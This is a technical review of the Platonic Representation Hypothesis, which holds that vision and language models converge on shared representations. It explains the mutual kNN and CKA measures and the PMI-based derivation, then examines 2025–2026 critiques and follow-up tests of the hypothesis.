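# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: criticisms and follow-up tests

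## What the 2024 paper claimed, how it measured it and which limits it admitted

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that artificial neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, even when one has learned only from images and another only from text. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed it in a position paper (a paper that argues for a view) at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) combined a survey of older results with two new experiments and a mathematical argument about which representation the networks would converge on.

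The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In the hypothesis, the training data are the shadows and the networks are the prisoners. Isola said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

### Three claims in one sentence

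*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* states that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (types of data, such as images, text or audio) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". This statement contains three claims, and a stronger one could be false even if the milder ones are true.

The paper's weakest claim is that different networks' representations are becoming more similar. This describes a trend, so two networks' representations could still be very different today. A stronger claim is that the trend crosses modalities, so that the representations of a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences also become more alike. The strongest claim is that the networks are converging on a model of the world that produced the data, and not just on features they share because people build and train them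 in similar ways.

Similarity between vision and language models is important evidence for the paper's claim that models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If stronger models trained on the same data have more similar representations, Quanta Magazine explains, they may only have become better at picking up the quirks of that dataset. Similarity between models trained on different data is better evidence for the claim, and similarity between a vision model and a language model is stronger still.

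Huh and colleagues also predicted that training on sentences should help improve a vision model, and training on images should help improve a language model. A simple function should be enough to translate between the representations of two modalities, and language models should acquire some grounding in the visual world without training on images. Huh and colleagues also suggested that larger models might make fewer false statements if their training data are varied enough and preserve enough information about the world.

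### From vectors to a score

Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. Comparing two networks' vectors directly makes no sense, because the seventeenth number in one network has nothing to do with the seventeenth in another, and the lists often differ in length.

The authors therefore compare similarities. Within one network they take the inner product of two inputs' vectors, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

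K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

This function K is the network's kernel. For vectors of equal length, a high value means that the network places the two inputs close together. Representational alignment is the degree to which two kernels agree, and is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. Comparing a vision model with a language model requires images paired with captions. The vision model gives the similarity between each pair of images, the language model gives the similarity between their captions, and the two sets of similarities are compared. If they match, "apple" is about as close to "orange" for the language model as a picture of an apple is to a picture of an orange for the vision model.

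There are many ways to score such a match. The authors chose the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score, or mutual kNN, mainly because an older measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), had shown them only a weak trend. For each of n items, find the k other items closest to it in the first network, and call this set Sᵢ. Do the same in the second network to get Tᵢ. Count the items that the two sets have in common, divide by k, and average over all items:

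mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

The score runs from 0, where the networks share no neighbors, to 1, where every item has the same k neighbors in both.

In the cross-modal experiment, with k = 10 and n = 1,024, the score rises to 0.16, which means that an image and its caption share, on average, 1.6 of their ten neighbors. If the two networks were unrelated, each of the image's ten neighbors would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among the caption's ten. The expected overlap would then be about 0.1 neighbors, giving a score of about 0.0098. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the general formula for this chance level, k/(n − 1), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The observed overlap is about sixteen times the chance level, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbors still differ.

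Mutual kNN is also a fairly weak test of agreement. The score depends only on which items are the ten nearest neighbors, not on their order or distances or on anything about the other 1,013 items. Yet on their project page Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same only if their kernels are the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this mismatch its central criticism. It arranges possible criteria of agreement in a lattice, an ordered structure, with the convergence that the hypothesis asserts at the top and neighbor overlap near the bottom.

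### The two experiments

For similarity within one modality, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" relied heavily on earlier work. A typical method is model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple learned connection and tests whether the hybrid still performs. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tried this in 2015 with vision networks trained on two different image collections. They found that the hybrids worked well and that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Others later found that a single linear map is enough to connect a vision model to a language model for captioning images and answering questions about them.

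The first new experiment compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant, trained to classify images, fill in masked patches, or match images to captions. The other 61 were ResNets, an older and usually smaller design. One ResNet was untrained, with random weights. The rest had learned by contrastive training, in which a network learns to represent related inputs similarly and unrelated ones differently, and many of them had trained on synthetic images.

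Huh and colleagues ranked the 78 models by how well their representations transfer to new tasks. For each of the 19 classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, they trained only a linear classifier on top of each model's existing features. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by the share of tasks solved and computed mutual kNN scores within each group, with k = 10, on 1,000 scene photographs from the Places-365 dataset. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another, while the weak ones were scattered, a pattern the paper compares to the opening line of *Anna Karenina* about happy and unhappy families.

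This is good evidence that competent vision models resemble each other more than incompetent ones do. But it compares models at a single point in time, so reading it as convergence requires assuming that future models will differ from today's in the same way that today's strong models differ from weak ones. Architecture, training method and training data varied along with competence across the 78 models, so the experiment cannot show which of these factors produces the similarity.

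The second experiment bears on the cross-modal claim. Its material was 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, drawn from a dataset called WIT. The language models, 11 of them by Quanta Magazine's count, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes and five types:

- classifiers trained on the ImageNet-21K collection
- masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image
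- DINOv2, which learns from images without labels
- CLIP, which learns from images together with their captions
- CLIP after further training on ImageNet classification

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should agree, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and reported the highest score. For each language layer it averaged the vectors of all the words in a caption, and for each vision layer it took the one vector that summarizes the image. It cut off extreme values and scaled the vectors to equal length before computing the scores. These choices matter somewhat; using only the last word's vector, for example, gave no strong signal. Gröger and colleagues point out that picking the best of many pairings raises the score even for unrelated networks, and more so for deep ones. The chance level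 of 0.0098 therefore applies to a pair of layers fixed beforehand, and the fair baseline for the published figures is somewhat higher.

Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP scored higher than the other vision models, as expected given that it was trained with captions, but lost some of that lead after further training on classification.

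In a follow-up with newer language models, those closer to DINOv2 also did better on a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicted this, since a more accurate model of reality should be more useful. But the result is weak support for the claim about reality, because larger and better-trained models improve at nearly everything. Closeness to DINOv2 and test scores can therefore rise together without one explaining the other.

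### The idealized world

Neither experiment shows what the networks are converging to. Huh and colleagues address that question with a mathematical argument about a simplified world, and they present the result as one of several possible endpoints.

The world in this model is a sequence of discrete events, z₁, z₂ and so on, drawn from an unknown probability distribution P(Z). Nobody sees the events directly. An observation is a function that turns each event into something measurable, such as an image or text. The function is deterministic and bijective, so every event has exactly one image and every image belongs to exactly one event, and the same goes for text.

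Now train a contrastive learner on the images alone. It receives pairs of images. Some are positive pairs, two images that occurred within a short time of each other, and the rest are negative pairs, two images drawn independently. Its task is to tell which is which, and its only means of answering is the inner product of the two images' vectors. Write P(a, b) for the probability that images a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) for how often each occurs overall, and q for the share of positive pairs in training. The odds that a given pair is positive are then q·P(a, b) to (1 − q)·P(a)·P(b). A learner that has reached the optimum gives the logarithm of these odds as its answer:

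⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] + log [ q / (1 − q) ]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If a and b each make up 1% of observations, they would occur together by chance in 0.01% of pairs. If they occur together in 0.1% of pairs, ten times as often, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. The second term is the same for every pair, so the learner's kernel is a table of PMI values plus a constant.

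Because each image stands for exactly one event, replacing events with images only changes the labels, so the PMI of two images equals the PMI of the two events behind them. The same is true for a second learner trained only on text. Up to a constant, both learners' kernels therefore equal the PMI of the underlying events, and so equal each other, even though neither learner was trained on the other's data.

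The argument depends most on the one-to-one assumption, which fails when different events produce the same observation. The word "apple", for example, fits both a red apple and a green one. The text learner gets a single observation with the pooled statistics of both events, while the image learner keeps them apart. Their PMI tables then no longer match, and further training cannot make them match. The argument also assumes that the same pairs of events count as "close together" in both modalities, and that the learners have enough data and good enough optimization to reach the optimum. Finally, it requires a set of vectors whose inner products give the PMI table exactly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that such a set exists if the world is smooth enough, a condition it calls somewhat strict and probably possible to relax.

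The argument also assumes an idealized learner, while most of the models in the experiments learn differently. The language models in the cross-modal test learn by predicting the next word, and most of the vision models learn by classification, reconstruction or some other method. Huh and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work in which practical contrastive and predictive models learn co-occurrence relations. This work makes it plausible that the argument extends to the tested models, but the derivation does not cover them.

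Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, try to strengthen the argument with a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn by giving related inputs matching vectors. They prove that such networks, trained separately on different modalities, end up with the same representation up to a rotation, provided that their training pairs link the same states of the world and that the best solution is unique apart from rotations. But the theorem again relies on the one-to-one assumption that every observation determines the state of the world behind it, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption describes only part of a photograph. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, concludes that the theorem does not apply to the experiments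 meant to support it. Li also points out that if every training pair consists of two views of the same state, training does not relate different states to each other. Apart from one boundary case, the best solution is then far from unique, and two equally good networks can have nothing in common.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that P(Z) is a probability distribution, not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a fair criticism of the looser phrasing about models recovering reality, but it applies less to the derivation, which ends in a definite object, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) kernel. The more serious worry is how little "reality" that kernel needs to contain. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, the shared model of reality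 is a table of what tends to occur with what, which is much less than most readers will take the phrase to mean.

### The limits the authors stated

Huh and colleagues raised most of the obvious objections themselves, starting with information that exists in only one modality. Language may be unable to convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and an image can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models with access to different information cannot arrive at the same representation, so they suggested a weaker version of the hypothesis. Under this version, models converge fully when their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise they align only up to a cap, which depends on how much information the inputs share and how much each model can hold. They left open whether the cap matters in practice, though longer captions raised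 the alignment scores in a preliminary test.

The choice of data makes this caveat more serious than it looks. The 1,024 Wikipedia items pair each image with one caption, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original study relied on this pairing without stating it as an assumption. Alexei Efros, a coauthor of that critique who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the dataset's images and text contain very similar information by design. He contrasted this with art museums, which people visit for something the catalog does not give them.

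*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also conceded that not every field shows convergence yet. Robotics had no standard way to represent states of the world, and slow, expensive hardware limited the amount and variety of its data. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether recorded robot episodes that lie close together in a model's image and text features also involve similar arm movements. Across 12 models that turn images and instructions into movements, this overlap correlated with the success rate on simulated tasks (r = 0.72). That is encouraging for the hypothesis, but it does not show that robot models are becoming more like one another, because the study compared each model with recorded motion.

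Two more caveats limit the claim about reality. First, researchers often want systems that reason as people do, and they favor designs that run well on available hardware. Either preference could make models alike even if quite different forms of intelligence are possible. Second, the argument covers only systems that must do well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts detached from reality.

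The remaining caveats in The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concern measurement. It acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to measure alignment, and reports that its cross-modal result depends on the measure and on the tasks the vision models were trained for. It leaves open whether a score of 0.16, out of a maximum of 1, indicates strong alignment blurred by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Later scores on the same 1,024 pairs are also far below 1. Balestriero and LeCun measured 0.154 between DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Their own much smaller text model, which learned from several descriptions of each image, reached 0.184.

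## Whether the similarity scores measure convergence

Huh and colleagues chose mutual kNN after they found only "a very weak trend" with centered kernel alignment (CKA), even among models of the same modality. The change is reasonable if mutual kNN fits the hypothesis better, but worrying if its main advantage is that it shows a clearer trend. To judge which is true, we need to know what kind of similarity each score measures.

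### What each score counts as similar

CKA compares two whole kernels. For n captioned images these are n-by-n tables, K for the vision model and L for the language model. After centering both tables, so that only departures from the average count, one multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

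The score is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. The formula multiplies and squares entries, so large ones count for much more than small ones, and the few directions along which the vectors vary most dominate the result.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts from the distance between every pair of items, which means 523,776 pairs for 1,024 items. In its usual form, it ranks the pairs from closest to farthest in each network and correlates the two rankings, so it compares the order of all the distances but not their sizes. Mutual kNN discards nearly all of this information and keeps only which items are each item's nearest neighbors.

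These scores can easily disagree. Suppose two vision models both place animals far from buildings, but one sorts the animals by species and the other by background. CKA and RSA will be fairly high because the models share the large division, while mutual kNN will be low. Now suppose both models group the animals by species, but one puts the birds near the fish and the other near the airplanes. Mutual kNN will be high, and CKA and RSA will be lower.

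Huh and colleagues defended the local measure by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. They also built a hybrid that computes CKA only over pairs that are among the k nearest neighbors in both networks. With k at its maximum, this is ordinary CKA. As they lowered k, image-text alignment rose more clearly with better language models. The choice of measure mattered less among the 78 vision models, because most of the measures they tried agreed closely.

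The defense works for many practical purposes, but it doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The derivation in the 2024 paper predicts that the two kernels will be equal up to a constant, and this applies to every entry, including the one for the orange and Bill Gates.

### Width, depth and shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues showed that some scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number d of entries in each vector. When d is very large, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so if two networks' vectors are pure noise, each item resembles only itself. Both kernels then approach the same table, with high values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and CKA gives them a high similarity score.

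For unrelated representations, CKA grows roughly as d/n while d/n is small, then levels off toward 1. Gröger and colleagues also prove that the inflation persists when the networks do share something. If n is fixed and d grows without limit, the measured score approaches 1 whatever the true similarity. In the 2024 experiment d/n ran from 0.19 to 8, so the effect there is large enough to matter. The chance level of mutual kNN, k/(n − 1), does not depend on d, and RSA stays near zero for unrelated noise of any width.

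The other cause is depth, because each image-text score in the 2024 paper is the highest over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs that could score high by chance, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The expected maximum grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. But large models are usually both deeper and wider, so the maximum is taken over scores that width has already raised.

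The remedy is null calibration, which measures how high the score gets when there is nothing to find:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the captions correctly matched, and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the maximum again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and take as threshold t the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
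4. Rescale what is left above the threshold:

calibrated score = max( (s − t) / (1 − t), 0 )

A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. In an invented example, a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. A pair of large models has a CKA of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.60, so its calibrated score is 0.05/0.40, which is also 0.125 even though the raw score is more than twice as high. The correction is small for mutual kNN. If the threshold were 0.02, a raw score of 0.16 would become 0.143.

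Gröger and colleagues then reran the image-text experiment on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they correlated the score with the language models' capability ranking. For linear CKA, the version defined above, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For mutual kNN with k = 10, it went from 0.85 to 0.84, and even with k = 100 it stayed at 0.79.

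The measure that the 2024 paper relied on therefore survives calibration. CKA fails, but the paper had already set it aside, and the failure is only partial. All 204 pairs remain above chance under calibrated CKA, and Gröger and colleagues' statement that it shows no systematic increase with model size is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. Still, the growth in similarity, which is what "convergence" refers to, mostly disappears under this measure.

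An initial correlation of 0.86 can be consistent with the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues saw with CKA, because a correlation measures how steady a rise is, not how steep.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which states that networks are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships. Different networks increasingly place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items do not seem to converge. When Gröger and colleagues used a form of CKA that responds only to distances between very close items, the raw scores were near 1 and the calibrated scores near 0, and for most model pairs the result was indistinguishable from chance.

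In their view, this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Two networks with the same overall geometry would have the same neighborhoods, so the Platonic claim implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. That logic is correct, but "refines" is generous, because the tests of the stronger claim came out mostly negative and confirming a weaker consequence gives it only limited support.

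Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why two models might place the same objects near each other even when the distances between objects differ. They propose that a network represents each object as a sum of a few attribute vectors. A fire engine and a red bus share the attributes "red" and "vehicle", so any good model will place them close together. The weight and direction of the "red" vector depend on the model and its training. For models with little noise, they prove that the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are close, while the wider geometry can still differ.

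They also dispute the explanation of the width effect. They argue that real representations are highly structured, so intuitions from random noise may not carry over. They suggest that wider models can keep their attribute vectors closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference and makes the representations more alike. If so, some of the similarity that comes with width is real.

The objection barely affects the calibration itself, because the baseline comes from the actual vectors with their captions shuffled and doesn't depend on a theory of noise. Gröger and colleagues found that this baseline rose with width in real vision models (r = 0.88) when the number of images was held fixed. If wider models gain real similarity, it should still show up above the baseline.

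### Which neighbors, or how far away

Mutual kNN is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the two scores therefore cannot show whether convergence disappears because of the global scale or because of the dependence on sizes. The paper sets out to vary these two properties separately.

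For this they needed a global measure that ignores the size of distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length that connects every item. It is built by going through all pairs of items from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect its two items. A tree for 1,024 items always has 1,023 links. The overlap score is the share of those links that the vision model's tree and the language model's tree have in common. For unrelated trees of n items, it would be about 2/n, or 0.002 here.

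You and colleagues then made both measures sensitive to distance by degrees. Each shared neighbor or shared link counts in full only if the two networks also agree on its length. They first divide all distances in a network by a common reference distance, to remove differences of overall scale. A shared link of length a in one network and b in the other then gets the weight

w = exp( −|log a − log b| / τ )

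where a smaller τ is stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01.

They applied this to the same 204 model pairs, with calibration throughout. The table gives the average agreement that remains at each level of strictness, and the average rank correlation between agreement and language model size within each model family.

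| Strictness | Neighbor agreement left | Tree agreement left | Correlation with size, neighbors | Correlation with size, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The falling percentages are weak evidence, because a stricter test lowers any score. The correlations are more informative, because shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the ranking of the models unchanged, but the link with size weakens a great deal. Local and global agreement differ clearly only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs still beat chance on neighbors and 40.2% on the tree. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, at both scales, and much less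 on distances. They found the same pattern with cosine similarity in place of distance, and with 143 pairs of video and text models.

You et al. are right to criticize the earlier comparison, but their claim about global structure is harder to accept because the tree is less global than its name suggests. Barring ties, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, because that is the item's shortest link. At most two items can share such a link, so at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join nearest neighbors, and mutual kNN already covers those. This probably explains much of the 0.968 rank correlation between the two measures across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

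Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would be a better test because it covers all pairs of items, uses only the order of their similarities, and stays near zero for unrelated noise of any width. However, neither the before-and-after trends of Gröger and colleagues nor the comparison by You and colleagues includes it. A calibrated RSA score that rose with capability would be much stronger evidence for global convergence than overlapping trees. For now, the evidence favors agreement about neighbors, and ten neighbors out of 1,024 items is a coarse standard.

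### Translation without a dictionary

All the scores so far require knowing which item in one network corresponds to which in the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, and tested whether one model's vectors could be translated into another's without any matched examples.

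The vec2vec method takes two collections of vectors, each from a million passages, with no passage in common. Small networks map both collections into a shared space and from there into either model's space. The networks are trained to make the translated vectors, as a collection, indistinguishable from the target model's real ones. They are also trained to return a vector to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and to preserve the similarities among the vectors in a batch.

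Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. For the best model pairs it always was, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct vector. Those top figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from models built on the same underlying network (BERT), whose vectors often match without any translation. Models with different underlying networks are a better test, because their untranslated vectors match no better than chance. For these pairs, vec2vec's translations were still closest to the correct vector 82% to 100% of the time.

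The vec2vec result is stronger evidence than a shared list of neighbors. The method has no matched examples, so it can use only the overall shapes of the two collections of embeddings, and those shapes must have a good deal in common for it to work. But they need not be the same, because vec2vec can bend one space considerably to fit the other.

Jha and colleagues trained the translators on Wikipedia-based questions and answers. The translators did much worse on medical records, where they found the right vector only 1% to 60% of the time between models with different underlying networks. The training is also unstable, and the team kept the best of several runs.

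These scores provide little evidence of similarity between image and text models. Jha and colleagues limit their own conjecture to models with the same training objective and the same modality. They tried CLIP, an image-text model, but gave it only text in the main comparison. Translation into CLIP's space found the right vector at most 35% of the time, and almost never for two of the five models. They also did not test whether larger models are easier to translate between, so the study shows similarity among current text models but not whether that similarity increases with model size.

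### Interchangeable is not the same as similar

The survey part of the 2024 paper relied on model stitching, in which a working hybrid of two networks is taken as evidence that they represent things in compatible ways. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) constructs cases where the hybrid works but the two networks clearly represent things in incompatible ways.

One experiment joined the front of a network trained to recognize plain patches of color to the back of a network trained to read handwritten digits in grayscale. The connection between the two halves was trained and tested only on color patches. The combined network sorted the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Random noise also worked, as long as it came in ten clusters. The connection only has to map each of the ten clusters to a region that the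 digit network already classifies as one of the ten digits, regardless of what the clusters represent.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes a related failure. If the connection between two networks is trained only for task performance, the second network can give the right answers even when the connection feeds it vectors quite unlike any it normally produces. Stitching judged by task performance can even fail to identify which layers correspond in two networks of the same design.

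This criticism does not apply to mutual kNN, which involves no trained connection. It also applies less to vec2vec, which has to find one passage among 8,192 rather than one category among ten. It does weaken the evidence from older studies that stitched image classifiers together. It is somewhat less damaging to the studies that connected vision models to language models through a single linear map, since writing a caption requires distinguishing far more than ten categories. But a successful caption shows only that the vision model's vectors contain the needed information in an accessible form, not that the language model had already arranged the same things in the same way.

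## Whether images and text still agree with more data, newer models and richer captions

The neighbor agreement that survived calibration was measured on a very small gallery, the set of items searched for nearest neighbors. If the query is a photograph of a car with its caption, and only one of the other 1,023 items shows a car, that item will be the nearest neighbor in both the vision model and the language model, and mutual kNN counts this as agreement. With thousands more cars in the gallery, the nearest neighbor in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption that names the same make, whatever the angle. The two neighbors would then no longer match, even though both are sensible.

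Koepke and colleagues use this car example to explain why they repeated the 2024 experiment with up to 15 million items. Their Wikipedia captions show the same effect. For a caption about a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog, the language model's closest matches in the small gallery describe a Welsh beach and a Swiss mountain. In a gallery of a million, they describe a beach on Schiermonnikoog and a map of its national park. Both of these matches are about the right island, but the map looks nothing like a lighthouse.

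### Ten neighbors among millions

For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA language model, mutual kNN on the original 1,024 items is 0.135 with k = 10 and 0.058 with k = 1. With 15 million captioned web images from the LAION collection, the scores drop to 0.008 and 0.001, respectively. The change of dataset may explain some of the drop, but the score also fell sharply when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the Wikipedia gallery alone to a million items.

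A score of 0.008 means that an item and its caption share on average 0.08 of their ten neighbors, or about one shared neighbor for every twelve items. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level, compared with about 14 times in the small gallery, because ten random picks from 15 million items almost never coincide. Models can easily score far above chance in a large gallery, since placing lighthouses near coasts and far from sandwiches already rules out most of the 15 million items. Even the few neighbors they do share are mostly near-duplicates, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

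The test is very strict, since any small difference between two networks can change the ten nearest items once the gallery is dense enough. Even so, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, or DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, still score between 0.35 and 0.62 in equally large galleries. These pairs have an easier task because both networks receive exactly the same input, while a caption leaves out much of the photograph. Image and text models therefore agree much less than two models of the same modality, but the comparison doesn't show why.

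Agreement remains stable if k grows with the gallery and always covers 1% of it, which means 10 neighbors among 1,024 items, 10,000 among a million and 150,000 among 15 million. This affects how to interpret the Aristotelian hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues, who found that shared local neighborhoods survive null calibration, because their neighborhoods also covered about 1% of the gallery. In a collection of millions, a neighborhood of that size could include every lighthouse and many other coastal scenes, so "local" here means something like "of the same general kind".

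The link with model strength follows the same pattern. In the million-item gallery, stronger language models still align better with DINOv2 when k is 10,000, which measures broad agreement, but they no longer do when k is 10.

### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that alignment with vision would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, including many released after that prediction. They fitted a line to the 2024 models and measured how well it predicted the alignment of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original set, on at least one benchmark. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average alignment, and negative for worse predictions.

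On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge (ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2), R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. Newer models do better on these tests, but their alignment with DINOv2 levels off. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning did not improve the fit. R² was 0.30 on HellaSwag and 0.49 on Wikitext, a test of text prediction, so the old trend partly continues there.

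Koepke and colleagues give more weight to the reasoning benchmarks because recent models are close to the maximum on the other two. This is reasonable for HellaSwag but less convincing for text prediction, which the 2024 paper used for its main cross-modal result. Even on text prediction, however, the trend does not continue under calibrated CKA and RSA.

An earlier version of the critique, from April 2026, stated that the trend "does not hold for newer models". The current version is more careful and describes saturation on reasoning benchmarks. It also notes that the test kept the vision model fixed. Alignment levels off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but a fixed vision model may limit how high it can go, and nobody has yet scaled up the vision and language models together.

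The captions may also be part of the problem. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on several sets of 1,024 captioned images. The table gives the correlation between alignment and the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
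|---|---|
| Wikipedia (WIT), short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend is clearer with clean, informative captions. Length alone does not explain this, because the heavily shortened DOCCI captions work nearly as well. On the full DOCCI captions, the correlation with scores on ARC, a science test, was 0.73. There was no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, although the 2024 paper had reported a link.

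Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists for newer models. Their result does not rule out saturation, because they correlate across old and new models together, and a curve that rises and then flattens also gives a positive correlation. Settling this would require fitting the line to the older models on DOCCI and checking whether the newer ones follow it. The study also measures only broad agreement, since it uses ten neighbors out of 1,024.

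### What a caption leaves out

Huh and colleagues proposed that alignment is capped because captions leave out some of what images show. If a caption omits the angle of a car, for example, no language model can recover it from the caption, however capable. But they noted that CLIP, which learns only what images and captions have in common, still does well on purely visual tasks, which suggests the cap might not matter much.

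"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports a preliminary test of caption length in which a language model condensed detailed image descriptions into shorter versions. The shorter versions aligned less well with the images, as one would expect if missing information lowers the alignment scores.

*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on artificial data. Each example had two inputs, with some features in common and others unique to one input. The correct label depended on a fixed number of features, and the researchers controlled how much information was shared by varying how many of these features were unique. They trained a separate network on each input and compared the two networks using CKA.

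The highest alignment the networks could reach fell as more of the information was unique to one input. Deeper networks aligned better when the two inputs carried the same information in different forms, but depth did little when much of the information was unique. When the inputs shared little information, the correlation between alignment and performance fell toward zero and was sometimes negative.

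They found a similar decline on the 2024 Wikipedia data after deleting characters from the captions and replacing pixels with noise. This is weaker evidence than the results on artificial data, because deleting characters destroys information without giving the text anything unique, and it produces garbled input unlike most of the models' training text. The artificial data support the cap as Huh and colleagues described it.

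Koepke and colleagues tested whether the cap explains most of the gap between images and text, using ImageNet photographs and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. They used the agreement between two good vision models as a ceiling and measured how close image-text agreement came to it. Longer captions improved agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Image-text agreement was then 83–92% of the ceiling in CKA, which mostly reflects the few main directions of variation, but only 51–58% in RSA, which compares the order of all distances.

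They conclude that the remaining gap is "organizational", meaning that both kinds of model capture fine detail but arrange it differently, so even a complete description would not close the gap. The plateau makes this plausible but does not prove it, since even 500 words leave out much of a photograph, and the later words may add little that a vision model responds to. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by checking whether a system can turn an image into text and then reconstruct the image without loss.

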